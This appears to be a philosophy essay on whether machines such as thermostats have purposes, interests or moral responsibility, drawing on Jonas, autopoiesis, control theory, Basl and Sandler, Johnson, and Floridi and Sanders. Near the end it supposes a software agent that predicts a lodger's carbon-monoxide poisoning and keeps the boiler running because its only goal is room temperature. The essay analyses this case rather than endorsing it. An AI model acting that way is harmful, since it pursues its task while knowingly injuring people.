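Jonas traced these concerns to metabolism, the constant exchange of matter and energy by which a living thing keeps itself alive. Unlike a stone, an organism must keep acting to continue existing, so its first goal is to do so. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". An organism is free because it keeps its form while its matter changes, and needful because it must get new matter from its surroundings.

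The argument about orders proves less than Jonas wanted. A conscripted helmsman who would rather be at home still behaves purposively when he holds the course, just as the man with the rubber bands did when he kept the knot over a coin at someone else's request. Jonas could reply that the helmsman has concerns of his own, such as staying out of the brig, but these only explain why he agreed to steer and don't make his steering purposive.

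A PCT theorist might reply that the theory already includes needs, in the form of inherited reference signals for variables such as blood sugar. But a need is not a reference signal. Antifreeze tastes sweet, and dogs sometimes lap it up although it poisons them. Such a dog gets the taste it wants from something it needs to avoid. Conversely, a woman asleep in a room filling with carbon monoxide badly needs to get out, but she can't sense the gas, so nothing in her acts against it. Jonas is therefore right that feedback doesn't amount to need, however many loops there are.

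The dog is also a problem for Jonas's view, since its purpose serves no need. So is a salmon, which swims upriver to spawn and then dies. Jonas could reply that a purpose doesn't have to serve a need, as long as it belongs to the kind of thing that has needs. That would cover the dog and the salmon, but he would then have to explain why a thing with no needs at all couldn't have a purpose.

Jonas himself argued for the connection from experience. He imagined an observer who knew all the laws of physics but had no body. This observer would see atoms gathering and dispersing, but nothing that marked off an organism as a unit. Jonas wrote that "life can be known only by life", meaning that people can recognise organisms because they are organisms themselves.

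Sachs reports an objection by Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward that this method projects human self-knowledge onto every other living thing. The method is also poor at excluding machines. A man running from a driverless car that turns whenever he turns will feel strongly that it is after him. If such feelings are evidence of purpose in a starfish, someone has to explain why they are not evidence of purpose in the car. The claim that only living things have purposes would be more secure if it rested on a difference that people could check without relying on their feelings.

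### Norms from self-maintenance

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a difference of this kind in 1972. They called living things autopoietic, or self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing the components that carry out those processes, and in doing so marks itself off as a unit. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane that keeps the reacting chemicals together. Ordinary machines are allopoietic, because they produce something other than themselves.

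Nahas explains that, in control terms, an autopoietic system is one whose essential variable is its own unity. In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos argue that autopoiesis also requires intrinsic instability. A cell soon falls apart if it stops making its components, whereas a thermostat can go unused for years and still work.

Maturana and Varela thought that talk of purpose was dispensable for both cells and thermostats. They argued that once a biologist has explained how the reactions in a cell rebuild its membrane, adding that this is what the reactions are for explains nothing further. Varela later changed his mind and accepted Jonas's argument from experience in a paper with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death, though his description of how a cell is organised had hardly changed. As Nahas concludes, one can understand what is distinctive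 about living organisation and still doubt that it gives living things purposes.

Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich and others have tried to remove this doubt without relying on Jonas's argument from experience. Their organisational account, which Sachs defends, is about constraints, meaning anything that limits what a process can do, as an artery limits where blood can flow. A system has closure if each of its constraints helps to maintain another and is itself maintained in part by another. For example, the heart drives the blood that feeds the lungs, and the lungs supply the oxygen that keeps the heart muscle alive. The body still has to take in food and air, so it is open to energy and matter even though its constraints form a closed set.

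Mossio and Bich argued in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (2017) that the end of a living system's activity is the system itself, because the activity helps to maintain the conditions on which it depends. This also provides a norm for the system's parts. A heart ought to pump because pumping maintains the body that maintains the heart, and a heart that doesn't pump fails by a standard that comes from the body rather than from an outside observer.

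In an ordinary heating system, the thermostat switches the boiler on and off, but the boiler does nothing to maintain the thermostat. Some cases are less clear. Many boilers light themselves when the water inside them gets close to freezing, because ice would burst the pipes and ruin the boiler. Such a boiler protects itself, including the sensor that triggers the protection, although it can't replace any of its parts. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Sachs follows Moreno and Mossio in excluding flames because a flame doesn't secure the conditions it depends on, such as its supply of wax, whereas a cell maintains its own membrane and finds its own food. But he concedes that it isn't entirely clear why adding more constraints should make the difference.

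The flame also raises a doubt about the norm. A flame needs oxygen to keep burning, but a flame that goes out has not failed at anything. A bacterium likewise needs sugar to keep living. The organisational account explains well how the bacterium does more than the flame to keep itself going, but it doesn't explain why continued existence should be the standard for judging the bacterium and not the flame.

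Powers compared PCT with Maturana's ideas in a 1987 essay, "Control Theory, Constructivism, and Autopoiesis". He called his own approach "considerably simpler", and added that readers could take this to mean less advanced. In a comment on aggression from the same year, he proposed, for the sake of argument, that the basic principle of living systems is "their ability to achieve control of what happens to them." Staying alive would then be one of the things an organism achieves by controlling what it senses, and its purposes wouldn't need a further source. In 1990 he said that only living organisms show control "naturally". That wording is compatible with control in a thermostat, which controls because an engineer designed it to.

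### Three problems for cybernetic purposes

Nahas draws on Jonas and two French philosophers, Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon, to raise three problems for the cybernetic account of purpose. They concern which thing has the purpose, what counts as failure, and what artefacts are. PCT descends from that account, so it faces the same problems.

If a mechanism steers a ship, it is hard to say whether the purpose of holding the course belongs to the mechanism, the mechanism together with the rudder, or the whole ship. An organism makes and maintains its own boundary, which seems to settle what its purposes belong to. Simondon compared organisms with crystals. A crystal grows only at its surface and stops when it has used up the solution around it, while an organism keeps renewing itself from within and maintains its capacity to do so.

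An experimenter can use PCT to identify a purpose without answering this question. Suppose two flats share a boiler and each has its own thermostat, one set to 18 °C and the other to 22 °C. There are two references and two controlled variables, and therefore two purposes, both of which an experimenter could find by opening windows and covering sensors. The result is the same whether the boiler belongs to one controller, the other or both. But if somebody asks *whose* purposes they are, the only answer PCT provides is the two loops. Nahas's problem is therefore serious for anybody who wants machines to own their purposes, but minor if the claim is only that they behave purposively.

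The problem about failure goes back to Jonas's discussion of a patient with cerebellar damage whose hand swings wildly as he tries to drink. Jonas objected that the cybernetic account couldn't explain why this counted as failure, since a badly damped machine that swings the same way is only doing what its construction makes it do. PCT has a good answer to this. The man's reference signal specifies a glass at his lips, but he perceives the glass somewhere else. He fails by a standard inside him, and an overshooting machine with a reference signal fails in the same sense.

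Canguilhem, who had trained in medicine, asked what makes the man *ill*. He thought that illness exists because people feel sick, not because doctors detect a departure from the average. In his view, even an amoeba prefers some conditions to others, and health is the ability to cope with new conditions by adopting new norms. He saw nothing like this in machines and wrote that "there is no machine monster."

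A reference signal can itself be wrong, as when a body maintains too high a blood pressure, and this is a problem for PCT. In PCT, that value counts as a mistake only by comparison with another reference, which might be mistaken too. On the organisational account, the value is wrong because it damages the body that maintains it. An ordinary thermostat has no such standard of its own, so a setting of 35 °C is wrong only for the people in the room.

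The third problem, Nahas thinks, is that explaining organisms by comparing them with machines gets the order of explanation backwards. Canguilhem pointed out that early machines such as pulleys were plainly extensions of the people who worked them, much as an organ is part of a body. Once machines had their own store of energy and could run unattended, people found this easier to forget and began to use machines to explain organisms. On Nahas's account, an artefact has a function because it contributes to some agent's goal, so nobody can explain what it is to be an agent by starting from artefacts.

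This view seems right about functions. A pulley is for lifting because people lift things with it. But it doesn't follow that everything purposive about a machine depends on its users in the same way. The thermostat with the slipped dial, for example, keeps the room at a temperature that nobody wanted. Canguilhem also distinguished machines from organisms on the grounds that each machine has one rigid purpose, while an organ can take over new tasks. This was reasonable in 1952, but it is much less true of a language model that can both translate letters and write computer programs.

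Nahas thinks organisms aim at more than survival. He proposes that agents are things that pursue a way of life, which consists of many different activities over a whole life cycle. This accounts for the salmon better than Jonas's view does, because dying after spawning is part of how a salmon lives. It also ties purpose less closely to metabolism. If what matters is how a thing's goals fit together over time, one would need a separate argument that only things that metabolise could have goals that fit together in that way.

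### Guidance from outside, and goals without brains

All of these philosophers assume that an organism's purposes come from within it. The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea deny this in *An Externalist Teleology* (2021). They argue that a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger field that guides it. A bacterium swims towards food by following a gradient of sugar. If a current pushes it off course, it can still find its way, because the gradient extends to its new position. A torpedo that homes in on the noise of a ship's propellers is also guided from outside, so on their view being alive makes no difference to whether a thing is goal-directed.

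Fields explain why the information a system needs is available wherever the system happens to be, which PCT tends to leave out. But a field can't determine a goal by itself. A hungry rat and a well-fed one can sit in the same smell of cheese, and only the hungry one will follow it. The woman looking for keys that have fallen down a drain isn't in any field that comes from them. McShea had suggested an answer in *Machine Wanting* (2013), which proposed that a want is itself a kind of field in the brain that contains and steers the processes that produce behaviour. That may be so, but then the source of the purpose, at least in the woman's case, is no longer outside the thing that has it. Babcock and McShea argue more persuasively against the idea that organisms are goal-directed entirely by themselves than for the idea that goals always come from outside.

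The biologist Michael Levin widens the range of things with goals in another way. In one experiment, he and his colleagues altered tadpoles so that their eyes, jaws and nostrils were in the wrong places. The organs moved along paths never taken in normal development, and many of the tadpoles still became frogs with more or less normal faces. A system that is controlling a result responds to a disturbance in this way. In another experiment, researchers cut up flatworms and briefly treated the pieces with a chemical that blocks the electrical connections between cells. Some pieces grew a head at each end. Weeks later, the researchers cut those worms again in plain water, and the worms again grew two heads, although their genes had not changed.

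Levin describes the second experiment as rewriting the body's stored goal for its own shape. If he is right, an experimenter can reset an organism's reference from outside after all, much as a householder resets a thermostat. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he puts clocks, thermostats, dogs and people on one continuum, according to what it takes to change their behaviour. One has to rewire a clock, but one can reset a thermostat, train a dog and give reasons to a person. He thinks experiments should decide where a new kind of system belongs on the continuum, whether it evolved or was built.

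Levin's experiments are good evidence that purposive behaviour doesn't require a brain, but they are not evidence against Jonas, because flatworms and tadpoles are alive and every cell in them metabolises. Levin's case for including thermostats rests on his proposal for classifying systems, which Jonas would have rejected for the same reason he rejected cybernetics. Testing the claim that only living things have purposes of their own requires a machine that does for itself what organisms do.

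### A machine that feeds and repairs itself

Engineers have built machines that do a little of this. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter made small wheeled robots he called tortoises, which returned to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. In 2010 the Bristol Robotics Laboratory demonstrated EcoBot-III, which fed itself and expelled its own waste. Living microbes did the digesting, and like the tortoises, the robot could not make its own parts.

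Suppose an engineer leaves a robot on an uninhabited island. It gathers wood for fuel, digs ore, smelts metal and makes new parts to replace worn ones, both in itself and in the tools it uses to make parts. After fifty years nothing remains of the original machine. The robot has closure, because every part depends on others and helps to maintain others. It also has to keep acting to go on existing, because it would rust away if it stopped working.

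A follower of Jonas might object that the robot's needs are not real because somebody could switch it off for a year and start it again. But seeds can lie dormant for years, and frozen embryos have developed into healthy children after more than a decade. The robot also replaces its matter slowly, one part at a time as each wears out, whereas a cell does so constantly. Bich and Arnellos could reasonably say that steel parts lack the instability that autopoiesis requires. But this seems to be a matter of degree, since a person's tooth enamel is never replaced. It's also hard to see why a need should be less real because it becomes urgent slowly.

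It also wouldn't matter that an engineer designed the robot, because the organisational account concerns how a system maintains itself now, not how it began. This is an advantage in biology, where researchers can use the account to explain what a heart is for without appealing to evolutionary history. But it means that a designed machine with the right organisation would have purposes of its own as fully as a mouse does.

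Defenders of the view could say that the island robot is alive. Their conclusion would then stay true, but it would exclude only machines that don't maintain themselves, rather than all designed machines. If they say instead that the robot isn't alive, they have to give up the premise that only living things must act to go on existing. They could then keep the conclusion only by adding another requirement, such as feeling, in which case feeling rather than metabolism would separate the mouse from the machine.

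Suppose the robot keeps its battery compartment at 20 °C with a thermostat of the same model as the one in the living room. Both would pass the test for the controlled variable, and no experiment on the thermostats alone could tell them apart. If purposive behaviour depended on need, only the robot's thermostat would behave purposively, even though both do exactly the same thing. It is much more plausible that both behave purposively, and that only the robot's thermostat belongs to something that would be worse off if it failed.

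Jonas and the organisational theorists are therefore arguing about what it takes to own a purpose, and they have to defend the premise that a system owns a purpose only if it has something at stake. A PCT theorist can accept that premise and still define purpose as a reference signal. But a PCT theorist who claims that the living-room thermostat owns its purpose in the same sense that a rat owns its purpose in searching for food has to argue that having an internal standard of success is enough, even if the system loses nothing by failing to meet it.

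## What purposiveness implies for a machine's interests and responsibility

People say that acid rain is bad for a maple, even though a maple has no feelings. If this is literally true, the usual explanation is that the maple pursues goals. Thermostats pursue goals too, so anyone who accepts this explanation has to decide whether things can also be bad for a thermostat.

Environmental philosophers say that a thing has interests, or "a good of its own", if events can benefit or harm it whether or not anyone else cares. A thing can have interests in this sense without wanting anything. For example, sunlight can be in a maple's interest.

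### Paul Taylor on borrowed goals

In *Respect for Nature*, the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor (1986) argued that every organism has a good of its own. (He is not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper.) He called an organism "a teleological (goal-directed) centre of life". A tree grows, heals its wounds and makes seeds, and whatever helps it do these things is good for it, whether or not anyone wants the tree to live.

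A critic could reply that a heat-seeking missile is also directed at a goal. Paul Taylor answered that a living thing's goals are original, while a machine's are derivative because they come from the people who made it. According to the lecture notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, he held that even guided missiles have no welfare of their own, and that when people say their car "needs" oil, the need is really theirs.

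This is convincing for the car, but a derived purpose can differ from the purpose it came from. The thermostat above the lamp reached its goal while its owner sat in the cold. Paul Taylor therefore needed to explain why a goal that somebody else supplied can't give a machine a good of its own.

### Basl and Sandler's parity argument

*The good of non-sentient entities*, by the philosophers John Basl and Sandler, approaches the question through synthetic biology. A bacterium that a laboratory designs and builds is both an organism and an artefact. It therefore challenges the view that organisms have goods of their own and artefacts don't, which Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, calls a "central dogma" of environmental ethics.

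Their argument for plants runs roughly as follows:

1. A flower's parts are there because selection favoured them for what they do. It makes nectar, for example, because nectar attracted pollinators to its ancestors.
2. Anything whose parts are there for such a reason is goal-directed.
3. Anything goal-directed has a good of its own, and whatever helps it to reach its goals is good for it.
4. So a flower has a good of its own.

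The same reasoning applies to a wheelbarrow. It has two handles about three feet apart because designers selected that arrangement for what it does. Basl and Sandler also mention thermostats and conclude that nearly all artefacts have goods of their own.

Basl and Sandler also consider what it might mean for a goal to be "derivative". On one reading, a goal is derivative if nobody can explain it without mentioning other beings. That would make poison ivy's goals derivative, since its toxin protects it only from animals that would otherwise harm it. On another reading, a thing's goals are derivative if people made it for their own use. But growers bred blueberry bushes for their fruit, and alkaline soil is still bad for the bushes. Basl and Sandler also imagine parents who use genes and upbringing to give their child a strong desire to be a musician, which is still the child's own desire.

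These replies seem right, and they show that a goal's origin doesn't determine whose goal it is. But the parity argument concerns how a thing's parts were selected, and PCT defines purpose by what a system does now. A wheelbarrow has no sensor or reference signal, so it has no purpose in PCT's sense. Conversely, if scrap metal fell together by chance into a working thermostat, it would control temperature without any history of selection. Basl and Sandler accept that, on their selection-based view, a flower formed by pure chance would have no goals and no good, even if it were identical to an ordinary one.

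The two accounts can disagree about what is good for a machine. Engineers selected a thermostat's parts for warming rooms, so on the selection account, a lamp beneath the thermostat is bad for it because the lamp's heat stops it from warming the room. Judged by the thermostat's reference signal, however, nothing has gone wrong. Paul Taylor's phrase about a centre of goal-directed activity is closer to PCT, and a parity argument based on it would imply that thermostats have a good but wheelbarrows do not.

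### What each reply costs

Basl and Sandler accept that artefacts have goods of their own. They imagine a world after people have died out, in which it would still be bad for a cast-iron pan to sit in water. But they say it doesn't directly follow that anyone must consider the pan's interests. They leave open the possibility that such interests have a weaker claim on us than a plant's, or none.

Basl later went further and argued that machines' interests don't matter morally. He imagined the last woman on Earth deciding whether to shut down her machines, and most people would agree that she may shut them down. Parisa Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, points out that this could be because the machines have no interests or because their interests are unimportant. She objects that someone who grants machines interests but denies that these ever matter should explain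 why. Basl also came to think that plants' interests don't matter morally, which gives up the conclusion that Paul Taylor wanted most.

The view that reaching its goal benefits a machine is even harder to accept if the goal is a reference signal. Suppose someone encloses a thermostat set to 20 °C in a small box that stays at that temperature. Its error disappears and doesn't return as long as the box works. If reaching its goal benefits the thermostat, this is about the best thing anyone could do for it. Turning the dial to match the room's temperature would be nearly as good. It is very hard to believe that either would be a kindness to the thermostat. Nothing comparable would help a maple in acid rain.

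A second reply is Peter Singer's view that only sentient beings, those that can feel, have interests. This excludes thermostats, since "perception" in PCT implies no consciousness, but it leaves open whether some future machine could feel. Its drawback is that acid rain could not harm the maple itself, only those who would miss the tree or who live in it.

Some philosophers also deny that wellbeing requires feeling. *AI Wellbeing* (Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that several leading theories of mental states, combined with leading theories of wellbeing, imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing, and that a system might have it without being conscious. For example, if satisfying a desire is good for whoever has it, a system with desires can fare well or badly. But this argument depends on the system having desires, and a reference signal lacks much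 of what a desire involves. The argument may apply to a software agent that has beliefs and weighs one aim against another, but it gives no reason to worry about a thermostat's wellbeing.

The remaining reply is to find another difference between organisms and artefacts. Basl and Sandler tried several. Being alive isn't enough by itself, because the question is why being alive should matter. Responding to changes doesn't distinguish organisms, because a computer also speeds up its fan when its processor gets hot. Self-maintenance separates trees from thermostats, but not from the robot that rebuilds itself on an island.

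Moosavi proposes that the difference is who benefits. On her view, calling something a function assumes that some being is better off when the function succeeds. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function because only that helps the animal. The heart itself isn't the beneficiary. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, and carrying people is its function because people want to travel. A tree's roots absorb water whether or not anyone outside the tree gains from it, so the beneficiary must be the tree. This also gives sensible results for a Merino sheep. Breeders gave it long wool for their own ends, but its legs and heart serve the sheep.

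The drawback is that biology would have to include facts about what is good for things, and no description of causes could replace those facts. Moosavi acknowledges that many philosophers of biology reject this.

She also claims that if an artefact popped into existence in a world without people, nothing it did could count as a failure. PCT gives a reason to doubt this. The thermostat that chance assembled from scrap would have an error signal whenever its sensor was too cold, and in one clear sense it would be failing until it removed the error. She could grant this and still ask who was worse off in the meantime, which we can't tell from a reference signal. Eyes, to use one of her examples, can succeed or fail at seeing, but the person who has them is the one who benefits. The third premise of the parity argument is therefore the one PCT can't support, because a system can have a standard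 of success without gaining anything by meeting it.

### A heater that poisons a lodger

Questions about responsibility arise even for machines that can't be harmed. Suppose a landlord installs a boiler with a thermostat in the living room. The thermostat learns by trying different patterns of burning and keeping whichever holds the temperature steadiest, and over the winter it settles on long, slow burns. A bird's nest has partly blocked the flue, which makes slow burns produce more carbon monoxide. The gas seeps into the bedroom above, where a lodger is asleep. The living room stays at 20 °C all night, and in the morning an ambulance takes the lodger to hospital.

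The heater met its reference, and the poisoning was a side effect of its control. An investigator could confirm this with the test for the controlled variable, by showing that the boiler responds when the living room cools but not when the gas in the bedroom rises or falls. Under PCT, therefore, the heater wasn't trying to poison anyone.

A person can be blamed for a side effect they did not aim to produce. A man who burns rubbish in his garden may aim only to get rid of it, but his neighbours can still blame him for the smoke if he could have foreseen it. Blame for a side effect depends on what someone could have foreseen and whether they took enough care, and neither of these is a reference signal.

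### Johnson on designers and users

In *Computer systems*, Deborah Johnson (2006) sets out five conditions that behaviour traditionally has to meet to count as an action open to moral judgement. The agent must have mental states, including an "intending to act", and must do something outwardly. The mental states must cause this outward behaviour. The behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone whom it can help or harm.

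The heater meets most of these. The boiler fires, a state inside the thermostat causes it to fire, gas escapes, and the gas harms the lodger. Johnson thinks that computer systems in general meet the same ones but fail the rest because they have no mental states, and that they would still lack an intending to act even if their states counted as mental. Her example is two men who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman who seems about to do something terrible. One man shoots the woman and the other doesn't. Johnson attributes the difference to their intending, which comes from each man's freedom.

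Johnson attributes the difference between the two men to freedom, which a thermostat lacks even though it has a reference signal. A PCT theorist might instead attribute it to a reference signal that one man set and the other didn't, and that could well be part of the explanation. Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, and says nobody can know whether an unpredictable computer is free in the way people are. That is a reason to doubt that machines can be responsible, but it doesn't prove that they never could be. Philosophers who think freedom is compatible with ordinary causes would want a different test.

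She holds that computer systems have intentionality, by which she means that designers have made them ready to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. This is much weaker than the "aboutness" Searle meant. When someone uses such a system, the designer, the artefact and the user all contribute to what happens. In her simplest example, a child steps on a landmine years after a war. Neither the designers nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded.

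A landmine has a function but controls nothing, so Johnson's account doesn't depend on purposiveness. This helps when deciding whom to blame, because the landlord who never had the flue inspected is at fault whether the boiler has a thermostat or a simple switch. But purposiveness makes a practical difference that her account leaves out. If another tenant feels unwell and opens the living-room window, the room cools, the boiler runs longer and more gas reaches the bedroom. Unlike a landmine, a control system can work harder when something disturbs it, so its designer has to consider the side effects of that extra work as well as those of normal operation.

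Johnson also discusses a program that plants worms in other people's computers and learns better ways of getting in. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does. She thinks this changes nothing, except that they are taking a risk and ought to be careful. The same seems true of the heater. Although no engineer chose the long, slow burns, one did decide to let the machine experiment with a flame while measuring only temperature.

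### Floridi and Sanders on levels of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that artificial agents can be moral agents. In their view, whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features someone has chosen to observe. At a given level, an agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

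Suppose a tenant records the dial's setting and when the boiler runs. At her level, the heater responds when she turns the dial, switches itself on and off when she hasn't touched it, and changes its switching pattern over the winter, so it meets all three conditions for being an agent. An engineer who also records the temperature and can read the program will find that every switch follows a change in temperature and every new pattern follows from a fixed learning rule. At the engineer's level, the heater is neither autonomous nor adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

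In PCT, a machine's purpose doesn't depend on the level at which someone describes it. A tenant who ignores temperature may never discover what the heater controls, but the heater controls the same variable however she describes it. Someone who wants to call the heater a moral agent must therefore argue from the level of description rather than from its purpose.

Floridi and Sanders define a morally good agent as one whose actions all respect a threshold, and a morally evil agent as one with any action that violates it. If the threshold is 30 parts per million of carbon monoxide in a bedroom, the heater is evil at the tenant's level of abstraction once she adds gas meter readings to her records. This threshold exists only in the judgement of the people assessing the heater. It is a little like a reference signal, in that it sets a standard for a variable, but nothing in the heater compares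 the gas level with it.

The word "evil" makes Floridi and Sanders's disagreement with Johnson sound larger than it is. They separate morality from responsibility, and allow for moral agents that have no free will, mental states or responsibility. They could call the heater a source of evil without blaming it, and Johnson doesn't blame it either. She fears that people who treat a computer system as an independent moral agent will overlook those who built and deployed it. An inspector can avoid this by condemning the heater and also questioning the landlord. The danger is greater when a company benefits from saying that the machine decided.

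*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) is a reply that uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between people and computers. It raises the question of whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The tenant's records make the heater look autonomous, but they can't free the engineer of responsibility, because her responsibility depends on what she could have foreseen from what she knew, not on what the tenant observed.

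### What responsibility would take

Some philosophers excuse machines from moral responsibility because of where their goals come from. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Elena Popa accepts that AI systems can identify and pursue goals, but argues that they can't be morally responsible because they depend on human goals and values built into their design. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Simon Courtenage (2023) similarly argues that machines may choose their actions but are excused because their designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind those choices.

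The child whose parents made her want to be a musician is also a problem for the argument that a designed origin excuses a machine. If she grows up and steals a violin, her parents' influence is a poor excuse, because she could have asked whether her ambition justified a theft and decided that it didn't. A designed origin excuses a machine only if it also leaves the machine unable to question its goals in a similar way. That is true of the heater, which can't question its 20 °C target, but it would have to be shown separately for a machine that can revise its goals.

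Adding a reference signal for a harm doesn't make a machine answerable for that harm. Suppose the landlord adds a gas sensor that shuts off the boiler above 30 parts per million. The heater now controls the gas as well as the temperature, and the house is much safer. But if the sensor fails, people will blame whoever should have tested it.

Suppose a software agent runs the heating, reads an engineer's warning about the flue and correctly predicts that the lodger will be poisoned. If its only goal is to keep the room at 20 °C, the prediction produces no error, and the agent keeps the boiler on. It has the foresight the thermostat lacked, but it does not treat the lodger's injury as a reason to stop. Adding a higher-priority goal of keeping people safe would fix its behaviour. To hold the agent responsible, one would also want to know whether it could understand why the injury mattered, weigh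 that against its instructions and answer for its choice. PCT can describe one goal overriding another, but it does not explain what makes an override a response to a moral reason rather than an improved safety mechanism.
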